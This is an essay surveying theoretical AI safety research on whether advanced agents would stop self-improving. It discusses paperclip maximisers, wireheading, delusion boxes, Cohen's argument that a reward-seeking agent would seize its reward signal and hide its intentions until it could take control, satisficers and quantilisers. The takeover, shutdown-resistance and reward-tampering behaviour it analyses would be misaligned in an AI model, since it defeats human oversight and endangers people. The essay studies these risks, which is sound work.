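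Readers of *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, proposed related limits on the energy and computing the machine may use and the area in which it may act. Another reader answered that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas and still thinks the machine would be extremely difficult to constrain. The machine takes a penalty written into its goal into account whenever it compares two plans, whereas a limit imposed from outside is an obstacle to the only thing it is programmed to achieve, and a capable machine might look for a way around it.

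Real systems rarely come close to this problem. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the decision to stop as one of several ways an agent divides up limited resources. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that real agents have limited information, computing power and time, so they have to act on a plan that looks adequate. A coding agent of this sort might run the tests, see them pass and hand in the work. Bostrom's argument is about a machine that does compare every option, and it applies more the closer a system comes to doing that. Designers could also tell the machine to accept, say, a 95% chance of success, but that approach has its own difficulties, which belong with the discussion of agents designed to settle for enough.

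Danaher was undecided. He wrote that outlandish possibilities might become probable with an advanced AI, "then again, maybe not". But the machine would keep checking endlessly only if (1) it is a strict maximiser, (2) its goal leaves out everything but the paperclips, and (3) either nobody can threaten the result or the order is worded so that threats don't matter. A mistake in writing the goal could easily produce the second condition. The third is much less likely for an early system than for a superintelligence.

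### Milk, deadlines and quotas

So far the order has limited how many paperclips the machine should make, but not how soon. Gallow considers an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He argues that it has no need to enhance its own thinking, develop technology, hoard resources or take your atoms for other uses, and that doing so would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

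An upgrade is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. Spending a minute checking traffic to save five minutes on the road meets that test, but building a chip factory to shorten a trip to the shop does not. A system that could redesign itself in seconds might therefore improve itself a good deal during one errand.

The goal also leaves open what the machine does after the delivery. It might have left the milk at the wrong door, in which case it could still deliver a replacement as soon as possible. The value of doing so depends on how quickly late milk loses its value, which the goal leaves unspecified. Suppose the value halves every ten minutes and the chance of a mistake is one in a million. A replacement that arrives an hour late is worth 1/64 of a prompt delivery, so the chance to make one adds only about 16 billionths of a prompt delivery's value to the machine's expected utility.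 For a replacement that arrives a day late, the figure has more than forty zeros after the decimal point. It is still above zero, so a machine with no other goals would keep checking, but almost any competing consideration would stop it.

If each minute of waiting instead lowers the reward by the same amount, the value of correcting a mistake doesn't shrink with time, so the machine will have as much reason to look for mistakes next year as it has today.

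A fixed deadline removes the problem more cleanly. Suppose the machine is told to deliver the milk by 10:10. At 10:11, nothing it does can change whether the milk arrived in time, so checking can't lead to a useful correction and has no value. The same is true if the order is to make a million paperclips by midnight tonight. The machine can't be certain its clock is right, but checking could help only if both the clock and the delivery were wrong. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of both is one in a trillion.

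At that point every action has the same or nearly the same expected utility, so the machine has no reason either to continue or to stop. Designers would have to add a rule for such ties, for example that the machine switches itself off.

How much a deadline discourages self-improvement depends on how much time it leaves. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources should make long-term investment in infrastructure or greater intelligence less valuable than simply starting the job. Without a deadline, a machine that places no value on finishing sooner could spend decades making itself more capable before making any paperclips, provided that this raises the chance of eventual success. A midnight deadline rules that out, but it doesn't limit how much the machine does before midnight. The machine might take over the factory next door as a backup, or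 set up a copy of itself, and the order gives it no reason to undo any of this afterwards.

### Ten million a year

A yearly quota, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year, might arguably be safer than a single order, even though it never ends. Taking over the planet to recheck this year's batch could provoke people to fight back or set off an unforeseen geological disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. Both seem more likely than a mistake that thousands of recounts have missed.

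A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose the machine's utility is the number of years, out of the next thousand, in which it meets the quota. Rechecking this year's batch gains at most one millionth of a year, while a permanent shutdown could lose a thousand years. Rechecking is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-a-billion chance of shutdown, and seizing the planet would add more than that.

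The quota discourages an elaborate recount of one batch far more than it discourages permanent improvements in reliability. Suppose an upgrade cuts the chance of a mistake from one in a million to one in a billion in every future year. Over a thousand years, the gains add up to about a thousandth of a year of successful production, which would justify a shutdown risk of nearly one in a million. The machine also still has a thousand years of production to protect, much like an agent whose reward signal is already at its maximum.

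All of this assumes that the quota is the machine's goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with a separate rule limiting how many it can make each year, is still a maximizer and has a reason to get around the rule.

### Regions the machine does not care about

Even if the machine has no interest in people or where they live, it might leave them alone and gather what it needs elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test this hope. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it has put into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the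 regions' final states, and it picks the plan with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same value to it. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start with but never leaves the agent with less than it put in, and at some step brings in something new. Building solar panels is the authors' example of an investment that pays for itself. They prove three theorems about such a region, on the condition that the cheap lunch uses only resources that the rest of the agent's plan leaves free:

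- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans takes resources from there.
- If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, *every* best plan takes resources from there.
- The same holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region's state.

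The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already agree with Omohundro will find them trivial. The agent doesn't spare the region because nothing there counts against taking the resources. Although space holds far more energy than the Earth, an agent can use both. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one would have to show that stripping the Earth would use up more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is implausible, since an average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and carries about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

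Their worked example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of ones, zeros and burnt-out bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a one or a zero, and spends a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions start with at least as many zeros as that region has bits, every best plan burns all of that region, or all but one bit of it. If the agent does care about the region, it still turns the bits there into ones or burns them, leaving at most one zero.

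This agent always has a use for more energy, but an agent with a finite order to fill might not. If the agent instead wanted only ten particular bits to be ones, and four of them started as zeros, it would need four units of energy. The first theorem would still allow it to burn a fifth bit, since that does no harm, but the second would no longer require it to, because no plan can beat ten ones out of ten. The agent would also have nothing to check, because the model contains no chance events and the agent knows what each action will do.

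The doubt Bostrom raises about the paperclips meets the second theorem's condition. If extra resources raise the chance of success by even a billionth, plans that use them are strictly better, and an agent indifferent to the human region takes them wherever it can do so without losing anything. But the third theorem gives some reason for hope. Once the order is finished, extra resources can raise the chance of success by at most the remaining doubt, perhaps one in a million. If the agent valued leaving the human region as it is at just one thousandth of a completed order, it would lose far more than it gained by stripping the region. That small preference would not restrain an agent that could always use more paperclips. It would also have to be a preference for leaving the region alone, because in the Bit Universe an agent with its own preferences about how the region should look changes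 it to match them.

Gallow disputes the model's premise that extra resources are never a disadvantage because they only add options. He points out that a longer menu takes longer to choose from, and that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. He also objects to the step from "this would be useful to have" to "the agent will try to get it". Being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. The cheap-lunch condition deals with part of this, since it excludes investments that never return what was put in. The model still leaves out the chance that people notice and resist, which was the main thing holding back the paperclip machine.

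Other philosophers disagree about how much such results show. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves a proposition that, it argues, offers some support for the view that resources are useful to agents with many different goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges arguments that rest on this kind of convergence, including the argument that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A small order with a fixed deadline is plausibly one such goal, at least once the deadline has passed.

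The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares addresses self-improvement less directly. It places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so the agent has no hardware to upgrade. They suggest representing extra computing power as a resource that lets the agent act more often, but admit that this is somewhat ad hoc. Under that representation, the theorems apply to a faster computer just as they do to a stock of energy, and a faster computer would be useful to a machine that had finished its order only while the machine could still find and correct a mistake.

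## An agent that controls its own reward signal

The paperclip machine has to produce its result in the outside world, where it can miscount and people can interfere. A system whose goal is the reward signal itself might be able to set that signal to its maximum directly. In the strongest form of the stopping argument, a clever enough system would do this and then lose interest in everything else, including becoming more intelligent.

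### The Lebowski theorem

The word "wireheading" goes back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever wired to an implanted electrode. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that the rats pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and ignored food and water until they died. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading in AI as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward. A system that wireheads interferes with the measurement of reward, whereas in reward hacking the reward usually measures what its designers built it to measure, but that is a poor stand-in for what they wanted.

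In 2018, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort. The theorem has no proof, and the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as "tongue-in-cheek". The post also notes that a similar idea appears in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where clever machines consider whether doing a task is easier than getting out of it, and some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

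A machine able to turn the solar system into paperclips could presumably also change a number in its own memory, which would be quicker and less risky. On a sympathetic reading of the joke, this is a safeguard, because a system would discover the hack long before it could take over the world and would then have no use for more intelligence.

Critics object to the word "bother" because it suggests a lazy machine. A maximiser doesn't avoid effort for its own sake, and will carry out a difficult plan for even a tiny gain. A machine whose goal is to make actual paperclips gains nothing by changing its paperclip counter, because that makes no paperclips. The theorem applies at most to systems that pursue reward itself, and it is disputed whether training produces such systems.

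Even an agent that controls its own reward signal may not stop improving itself. Amodei and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop" using it, which could cause trouble if the agent operates for a long time. If the agent did become inert, it would be useless to its developers, who would probably build another whose reward signal was harder to access.

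Something like this happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules of thumb and goals. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved this by moving the code for the reward function to where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

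### Agents that got stuck on an easy reward

A recent experiment gives the sympathetic reading some support. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents in a simulated grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent got a reward for reaching the goal. It also had three "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, which grew over time, and it got extra reward for relieving them. This extra reward was capped at 0.75 per attempt, the total level of need at the start.

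Some agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero but did not help with the task. With this action available, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs did so with the action available and 20 of 20 without it.

These agents could have earned more reward, though. An attempt that failed at the task could earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that in every layout an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also solving the task. The training algorithm didn't find this plan, and the agents kept choosing actions almost at random. In the first task, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough to make every run succeed.

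An easy source of reward can therefore keep a weak learner from ever becoming capable. But a better learner would have collected the easy reward and then the rest. Nothing in the grid world could switch the agents off, so they also had no reason to protect their supply of reward.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents that always find the best plan would do if they could change their own observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed. AIXI can't be built because it would need unlimited computing power. A program called the "delusion box" sits between the agent and its environment and can change observations before they reach the agent. The agent writes this program as part of each action. At first the box passes everything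 through unchanged.

They compared four agents that differ in what gives them utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | Sets the observed reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Fakes them, if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
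| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids constant use, because fakes reveal nothing about the real environment |

The first agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries to use the box, it can expect a reward of at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box is there and no less than 0 if it isn't. If it doesn't try, the most it can hope for is Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

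P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works. If the average is 0.9, the figure is 91%. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau avoid calling most of their results theorems.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations with fake ones, so they can no longer see the real world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite the reward, so it can still reason and see everything else, including any threat to its supply of reward.

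In the first half of the paper, nothing can harm the agents, so they lose nothing by using the box. In the second half, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau work through a simple case in which the environment can turn the agent into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and always gets a reward of 0. An agent that uses the box perfectly then gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its program stays intact. It behaves exactly like a "survival agent", whose only goal is to preserve its original program.

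This undermines the Lebowski theorem, because the agent still has something to lose after it has hacked its reward. The goal-seeking agent's behaviour is less clear, but it might first try to make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to stay alive, but watching the world leads to wrong predictions.

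However, the result doesn't show that the reward agent would keep improving itself. The model allows only two programs, the original and the simpleton, so the agent can't choose an improved version. The survival agent, as defined, would count any change to its code, including an upgrade, as death. It could still learn about its environment, but Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it would stop exploring. Once it thought an action was likely enough to delete its program, it would never try that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

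"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it doesn't deceive itself. It is also the agent least likely to stop, since no setting of the delusion box can satisfy it.

### Changing the goal instead of the signal

A system could also leave the signal alone and change the rule by which it values outcomes, as Menezes's inert superintelligence does. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it judges the future:

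- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have by then. The replacement would give it 1 at every step, the highest total possible, so making the change is optimal.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes. All changes look equally good to it, so it might damage itself by accident.
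- A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and also predicts how a change would affect its later actions. It foresees that a version of itself that scores 1 whatever happens would play worse chess, which is a loss by its present standard. So it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts out acting optimally will make only changes to itself that keep it acting optimally by its original utility function. It could still improve itself, for example by rewriting its code to choose the same actions with less computing. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a badly specified goal.

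The proof covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. According to a footnote, the chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that haven't happened. The original utility function in the example is the reward received, so a reward for a false win counts as much as one for a real win. An agent can therefore protect its utility function from any change and still use a delusion box.

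Hibbard proposed avoiding this by basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead of directly on its observations. Yampolskiy expected such agents to resist wireheading better, but after reviewing many proposals he concluded that the problem was still unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

The argument that a fixed reward would stop self-improvement is strongest for the hedonistic agent. If its new utility function assigns the maximum value to every possible future, including those in which it has been shut down, then no action is better than any other, and it has no reason to improve or defend itself. But if it receives the maximum reward only while it is running, it has a reason to stay switched on. Everitt and colleagues mention both an agent that cares only about surviving and one that doesn't mind being shut down, but they leave open when each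 would occur.

### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, makes the fullest case that a reward-seeking agent would keep acting. Cohen and Hutter's summary for The Conversation uses the example of a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

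The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Its experience fits both hypotheses equally well, because the two numbers have so far always been the same. The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera see a 1, regardless of how good the world is.

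In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, one of the hosts raised essentially the Lebowski objection. He suggested that the agent would find it easier to change a line of its own code than to take over the world. Cohen answered that the hack alone would not be enough, because people might shut the agent down the next day. The best plan would be to take over the signal and make sure nobody could take it back. Cohen and Hutter add that "more energy can always be employed" to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The agent would end up competing with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, including what people need to grow food.

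The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simplified form:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended (the number on the box) over the one about the physical signal (the number the camera sees).
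4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, such as taking control of the signal, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action available.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, if winning is possible.

In the essay, Cohen estimates a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents, a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30%, and a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35%. The figures for the other assumptions are 15% or lower. Cohen deliberately erred toward optimism about human survival in all these estimates and warns against using them to rank the assumptions.

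The third looks weakest, because it depends heavily on what the agent has experienced. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and a memory cell. Cohen accepts this for chess but argues that an agent doing useful work in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the second hypothesis adds little complexity.

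One of the hosts suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined using a button to signal this. He pointed out that the agent could adopt the slightly longer hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. But he was interested in whether designers could add enough complications to stop an agent from considering such hypotheses at all.

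The fifth and sixth assumptions matter more for an agent's timing. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that an agent unable to take over would be making a mistake by tampering visibly, since people would switch it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this point. Because Cohen worked on both papers, it extends the argument but doesn't independently support it.

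Bengio and colleagues compare the AI to a grizzly cub that does tricks for fish. As an adult, the bear can take the fish out of the trainer's hands. An AI rewarded for many different tasks might notice that each success ended with a high number in the same part of a computer's memory. By writing the number there itself, it could get full reward at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked. To keep doing this, it would also need electricity, spare parts and some way to prevent people from interfering. They argue that it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control. Until then, people could mistake it for a system with no ambitions beyond its work.

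### How much protection is enough

An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum is in the same position as the one in the earlier shutdown example, which received a reward of 1 per step until somebody switched it off. The value of protection from shutdown depends on the agent's discount factor. The table shows how much the agent gains by cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, and how much more it could gain by removing the remaining risk.

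| Discount factor | Expected total at 1% risk | Expected total at 0.1% risk | Gain | Most that further protection could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.980 | 1.998 | 0.9% | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 8% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 81% | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500 | 450% | 500 |

Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent, such as one that cares only about its next five rewards, shouldn't behave like the agent with the camera. His fourth assumption would fail because even a quick experiment would take up much of the time the short-sighted agent cares about.

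Short-sightedness is only a partial safeguard, since an agent would still accept protection it could get without giving anything up. The discount factor also means little without the length of a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight given to future reward halves every 69 steps, which is just over a minute if a step lasts a second and more than two months if it lasts a day.

Cohen thinks a patient agent would act to protect its reward even if that only cut its chance of missing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. But he also said that an agent almost certain of full reward forever would become warier of things nobody had done before, such as taking apart its own computer, because something might go wrong.

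Rewriting its own program carries the same sort of danger. Let q be the chance that a rewrite permanently breaks the agent, p the present risk of shutdown per step, and γ the discount factor. Even if a successful rewrite would remove all risk of shutdown, it is worth making only if

p > q(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − q))

Suppose q is one in a million. With γ at 0.99, the agent should stop rewriting itself once the risk of shutdown falls below about one in 100 million per step. With γ at 0.999, the threshold is about one in a billion. A more patient agent continues longer, but as long as γ is below 1 and every rewrite carries at least some fixed risk, there is a point at which it should stop.

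So protecting a maximal reward takes enough self-improvement to become secure, which could be a great deal, but not endless self-improvement. The agent may keep taking energy and other resources long after it stops rewriting itself, because it can build thicker walls around its camera without changing its own program. But if people keep building more capable systems, its defences may become inadequate, and it would have to keep improving itself to match those systems. It could stop sooner if it prevented people from building rivals.

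## Agents designed to settle for enough

An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum still defends it, because it prefers any plan with a higher expected total reward, however small the difference. Designers could try to remove that preference. One model is what Herbert Simon, in his account of bounded rationality, called satisficing, in which agents set an aspiration level and take an option that reaches it. An AI satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.

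### Three plans that all pass

Suppose a hospital gives a satisficer the job of keeping a drug in stock for a year. Utility is 1 if the drug never runs out and 0 if it does, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of success. The threshold is 0.95, and the agent finds three plans:

| Plan | Expected utility | Agent's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Order from two suppliers and keep a reserve | 0.96 | 40 hours |
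| Write a maximiser with the same goal and let it run | 0.999 | 1 hour |
| Seize the factories that make the drug | 0.9999 | 5,000 hours |

A maximiser would seize the factories. A satisficer has no reason to prefer or avoid that plan, because all three plans pass its test and the test doesn't rank them.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made a similar point about the second plan. His satisficer meets its target of nine paperclips once it is 90% sure of having built ten, so it wouldn't keep recounting them. But a maximiser never passes up a better decision, so it yields at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers. If the job is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, the easiest way to reach the threshold is to become a maximiser. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous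 as maximisers, unless people can write very good rules to prevent this change.

The word "want" in his title is too strong for the hospital's agent, because it could just as well order from the suppliers. One reader objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has nothing to gain by changing. Another described a case in which a satisficer does gain. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected winnings are 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so its expected winnings would be nine. Sally therefore has to rewrite herself before the toss to meet her target. A satisficer that could commit to a whole plan in advance would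 not need to rewrite itself, but it would have to play as a maximiser would.

The threshold also has to suit the circumstances. If one supplier closes and the first plan's chance of success falls to 0.94, only the two drastic plans still meet it. An agent that had chosen modest plans for years could suddenly choose a drastic one, even though nobody had changed its goal.

Designers might add a rule that the agent's expected utility must never fall below the threshold once it has reached it. A commenter on Armstrong's essay replied that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no more information. That would end its self-improvement, but it would also leave the agent unable to do its job, such as watching a drug cupboard.

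### A reward of exactly 0 or 1

Designers can apply the threshold to each outcome instead of to the average. Under Armstrong's definition, a plan with a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets a target of nine, because the average is ten. If no outcome can count for more than nine, that gamble is worth almost nothing. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which uses a proof checker to formalise Simon's idea, gives an outcome a utility of 1 if it exceeds the aspiration level and 0 otherwise. But an agent that maximises the average of this utility is again a maximiser, and it would seize the factories to get the highest possible chance of a 1.

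One proposal for yes-or-no rewards aims to deter an agent from taking over its reward signal. The agent would treat any reward other than exactly 1, however large, as 0. An ordinary reward maximiser could take over its reward signal and enter a number large enough to outweigh any punishment people could threaten. A yes-or-no agent can never get more than 1, so it would attempt a takeover only if that gave it a better chance of a 1 than honest work. If honest work succeeds 99% of the time, a takeover would need a more than 99% chance of success.

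People would then have to make honest work reliable and takeovers risky, and these aims can conflict. One suggestion is to roll a die after each accusation and punish the agent only on a six, which protects an agent that people have wrongly accused. Suppose the work itself fails 15% of the time, people wrongly accuse an honest agent 3% of the time, and they catch 60% of takeovers:

| Policy | Chance of a 1 from honest work | Chance of a 1 from a takeover |
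|---|---|---|
| Punish every accusation | 82% | 40% |
| Punish one accusation in six | 85% | 90% |

The leniency makes takeover the better choice. A fast enough system might also finish it before anybody could respond. An agent whose work fails 15% of the time also has a reason to become more capable.

Giving a badly specified goal a maximum doesn't make it safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the best policy for a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that some outcome ranks highest, so it covers objectives with a maximum.

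Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that falls over and does little harm when an untrained neural network controls its joints, but might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable if it were superintelligent and the untrained network supplied its goal. They conclude that avoiding catastrophe with such an objective requires limits on the agent's capability, and that the right limit would still yield valuable results. Safety therefore depends on stopping self-improvement, and the designers have to impose that limit because the reward won't cause the agent to stop.

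### Choosing among the plans that pass

Their agent always picks the best policy for its objective, whereas a satisficer needs some other rule for choosing among acceptable plans. Picking the plan that takes the least effort is an obvious rule, but it is the worst one in the hospital example, because writing a maximiser takes the agent one hour and ordering from suppliers takes forty. The rule would have to count work the agent delegates, as would the paperclip machine's energy penalty.

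*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) includes a penalty for computation in the agent's utility, so the agent stops searching for a better plan once the penalty for searching further would at least equal the gain. This rule is similar to the stopping condition for self-improvement. It limits how long the agent spends planning, but the agent can still find a destructive plan in a short search.

Another rule is to take the first acceptable plan. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on an algorithm that stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), published in November, studies what this algorithm does when its target is too high. The algorithm gives each action the value

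share of past trials × (average reward − aspiration level)

and an agent using it picks the action with the highest value. Suppose one action pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.4. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the first action's value is positive and grows with use, so the agent settles on it. With a level of 0.9, both values are negative, and using an action more makes its value worse. The agent keeps switching and ends up spending three-eighths of its trials on the worse action, for as long as it runs. So a satisficer can fail to settle because nothing available is good enough. Lowering the level after repeated failures would help, but if success also raised it, "enough" would keep moving away.

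How safe it is to take the first acceptable plan depends on the order in which the agent thinks of plans. An agent that starts with what hospital staff usually do would order from suppliers, but one trained to think of the most effective plans first might start with the factories.

Designers could also require the agent to meet several thresholds at once. Simon originally proposed a list of aspiration levels, and *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) applies the economist Reinhard Selten's later version of this idea to AI models with conflicting goals. A second threshold, such as a 99% chance of breaking no laws, would rule out seizing the factories. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that an agent with many such thresholds would find it hard to neglect the rest of what people care about. Armstrong replied that the thresholds can be combined into a single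 requirement that the agent's smallest margin above any of them be at least zero. A plan can meet this requirement and still exploit something missing from the list.

A rule favouring low impact would make such a list unnecessary, but it needs a measure of impact. If the measure is how far the world departs from what would have happened without the agent, every patient the drug keeps alive counts as a side effect. If the measure excludes intended results, designers have to specify them. The rule also has to cover whatever a successor does years later.

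### Choosing at random

If the agent simply picks at random from the three plans, there is a two-in-three chance that it does something drastic. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, studied this kind of satisficer, extending a 2021 theorem about maximisers. In their example, the video game character Pac-Man can die immediately by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. They give these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order and count how often each kind of agent survives:

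| Agent | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 of 6 orders | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 2 of 6 orders | 0 | 4 of 6 |

The satisficer picks at random from the two outcomes worth at least 3. If death is worth 0, the agent always survives. Otherwise death is one of its two acceptable outcomes, and the agent survives half the time. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reorderings of any utility function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They count survival and keeping options open as power because a living agent can still reach many outcomes.

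The result holds for many ways of choosing, including picking the outcome with the *lowest* utility and ignoring utility altogether. Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer is shut down a third of the time, exactly as often as an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random. So the theorem shows that lowering an agent's standards doesn't make it favour shutdown, but not that satisficers seek power. If a thousand acceptable outcomes keep the agent running and only one switches it off, a random choice will nearly always keep it running.

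The proof treats all reorderings of the goal alike, but designers choose a particular goal. Turner and Tadepalli also note that their results are not concerning if an AI shares human interests, and that the results do not apply if changing the AI's goal can't redirect its choices in the required way.

### Quantilisers

A random choice among plans gives a bizarre plan the same chance as an ordinary one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that instead takes account of how ordinary each plan is. It starts from a base distribution, which might give each plan the probability that a person would choose it. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random, with the more ordinary plans still more likely. Taylor called this agent a quantiliser. A 0.01-quantiliser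 for the hospital would choose roughly as a random member of staff would on their best day in a hundred.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the main guarantee. If a plan has probability D in the base distribution, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most D/q. Multiplying by the harm each plan does and adding up gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

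If one staff plan in a billion would cause a disaster, a 0.01-quantiliser chooses such a plan at most one time in ten million. The designers don't need to know which plans are disastrous or mention them in the goal.

What this costs in performance depends on the task. If the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are:

| Fraction q | Average score | Largest possible multiple of ordinary harm |
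|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1,000 |

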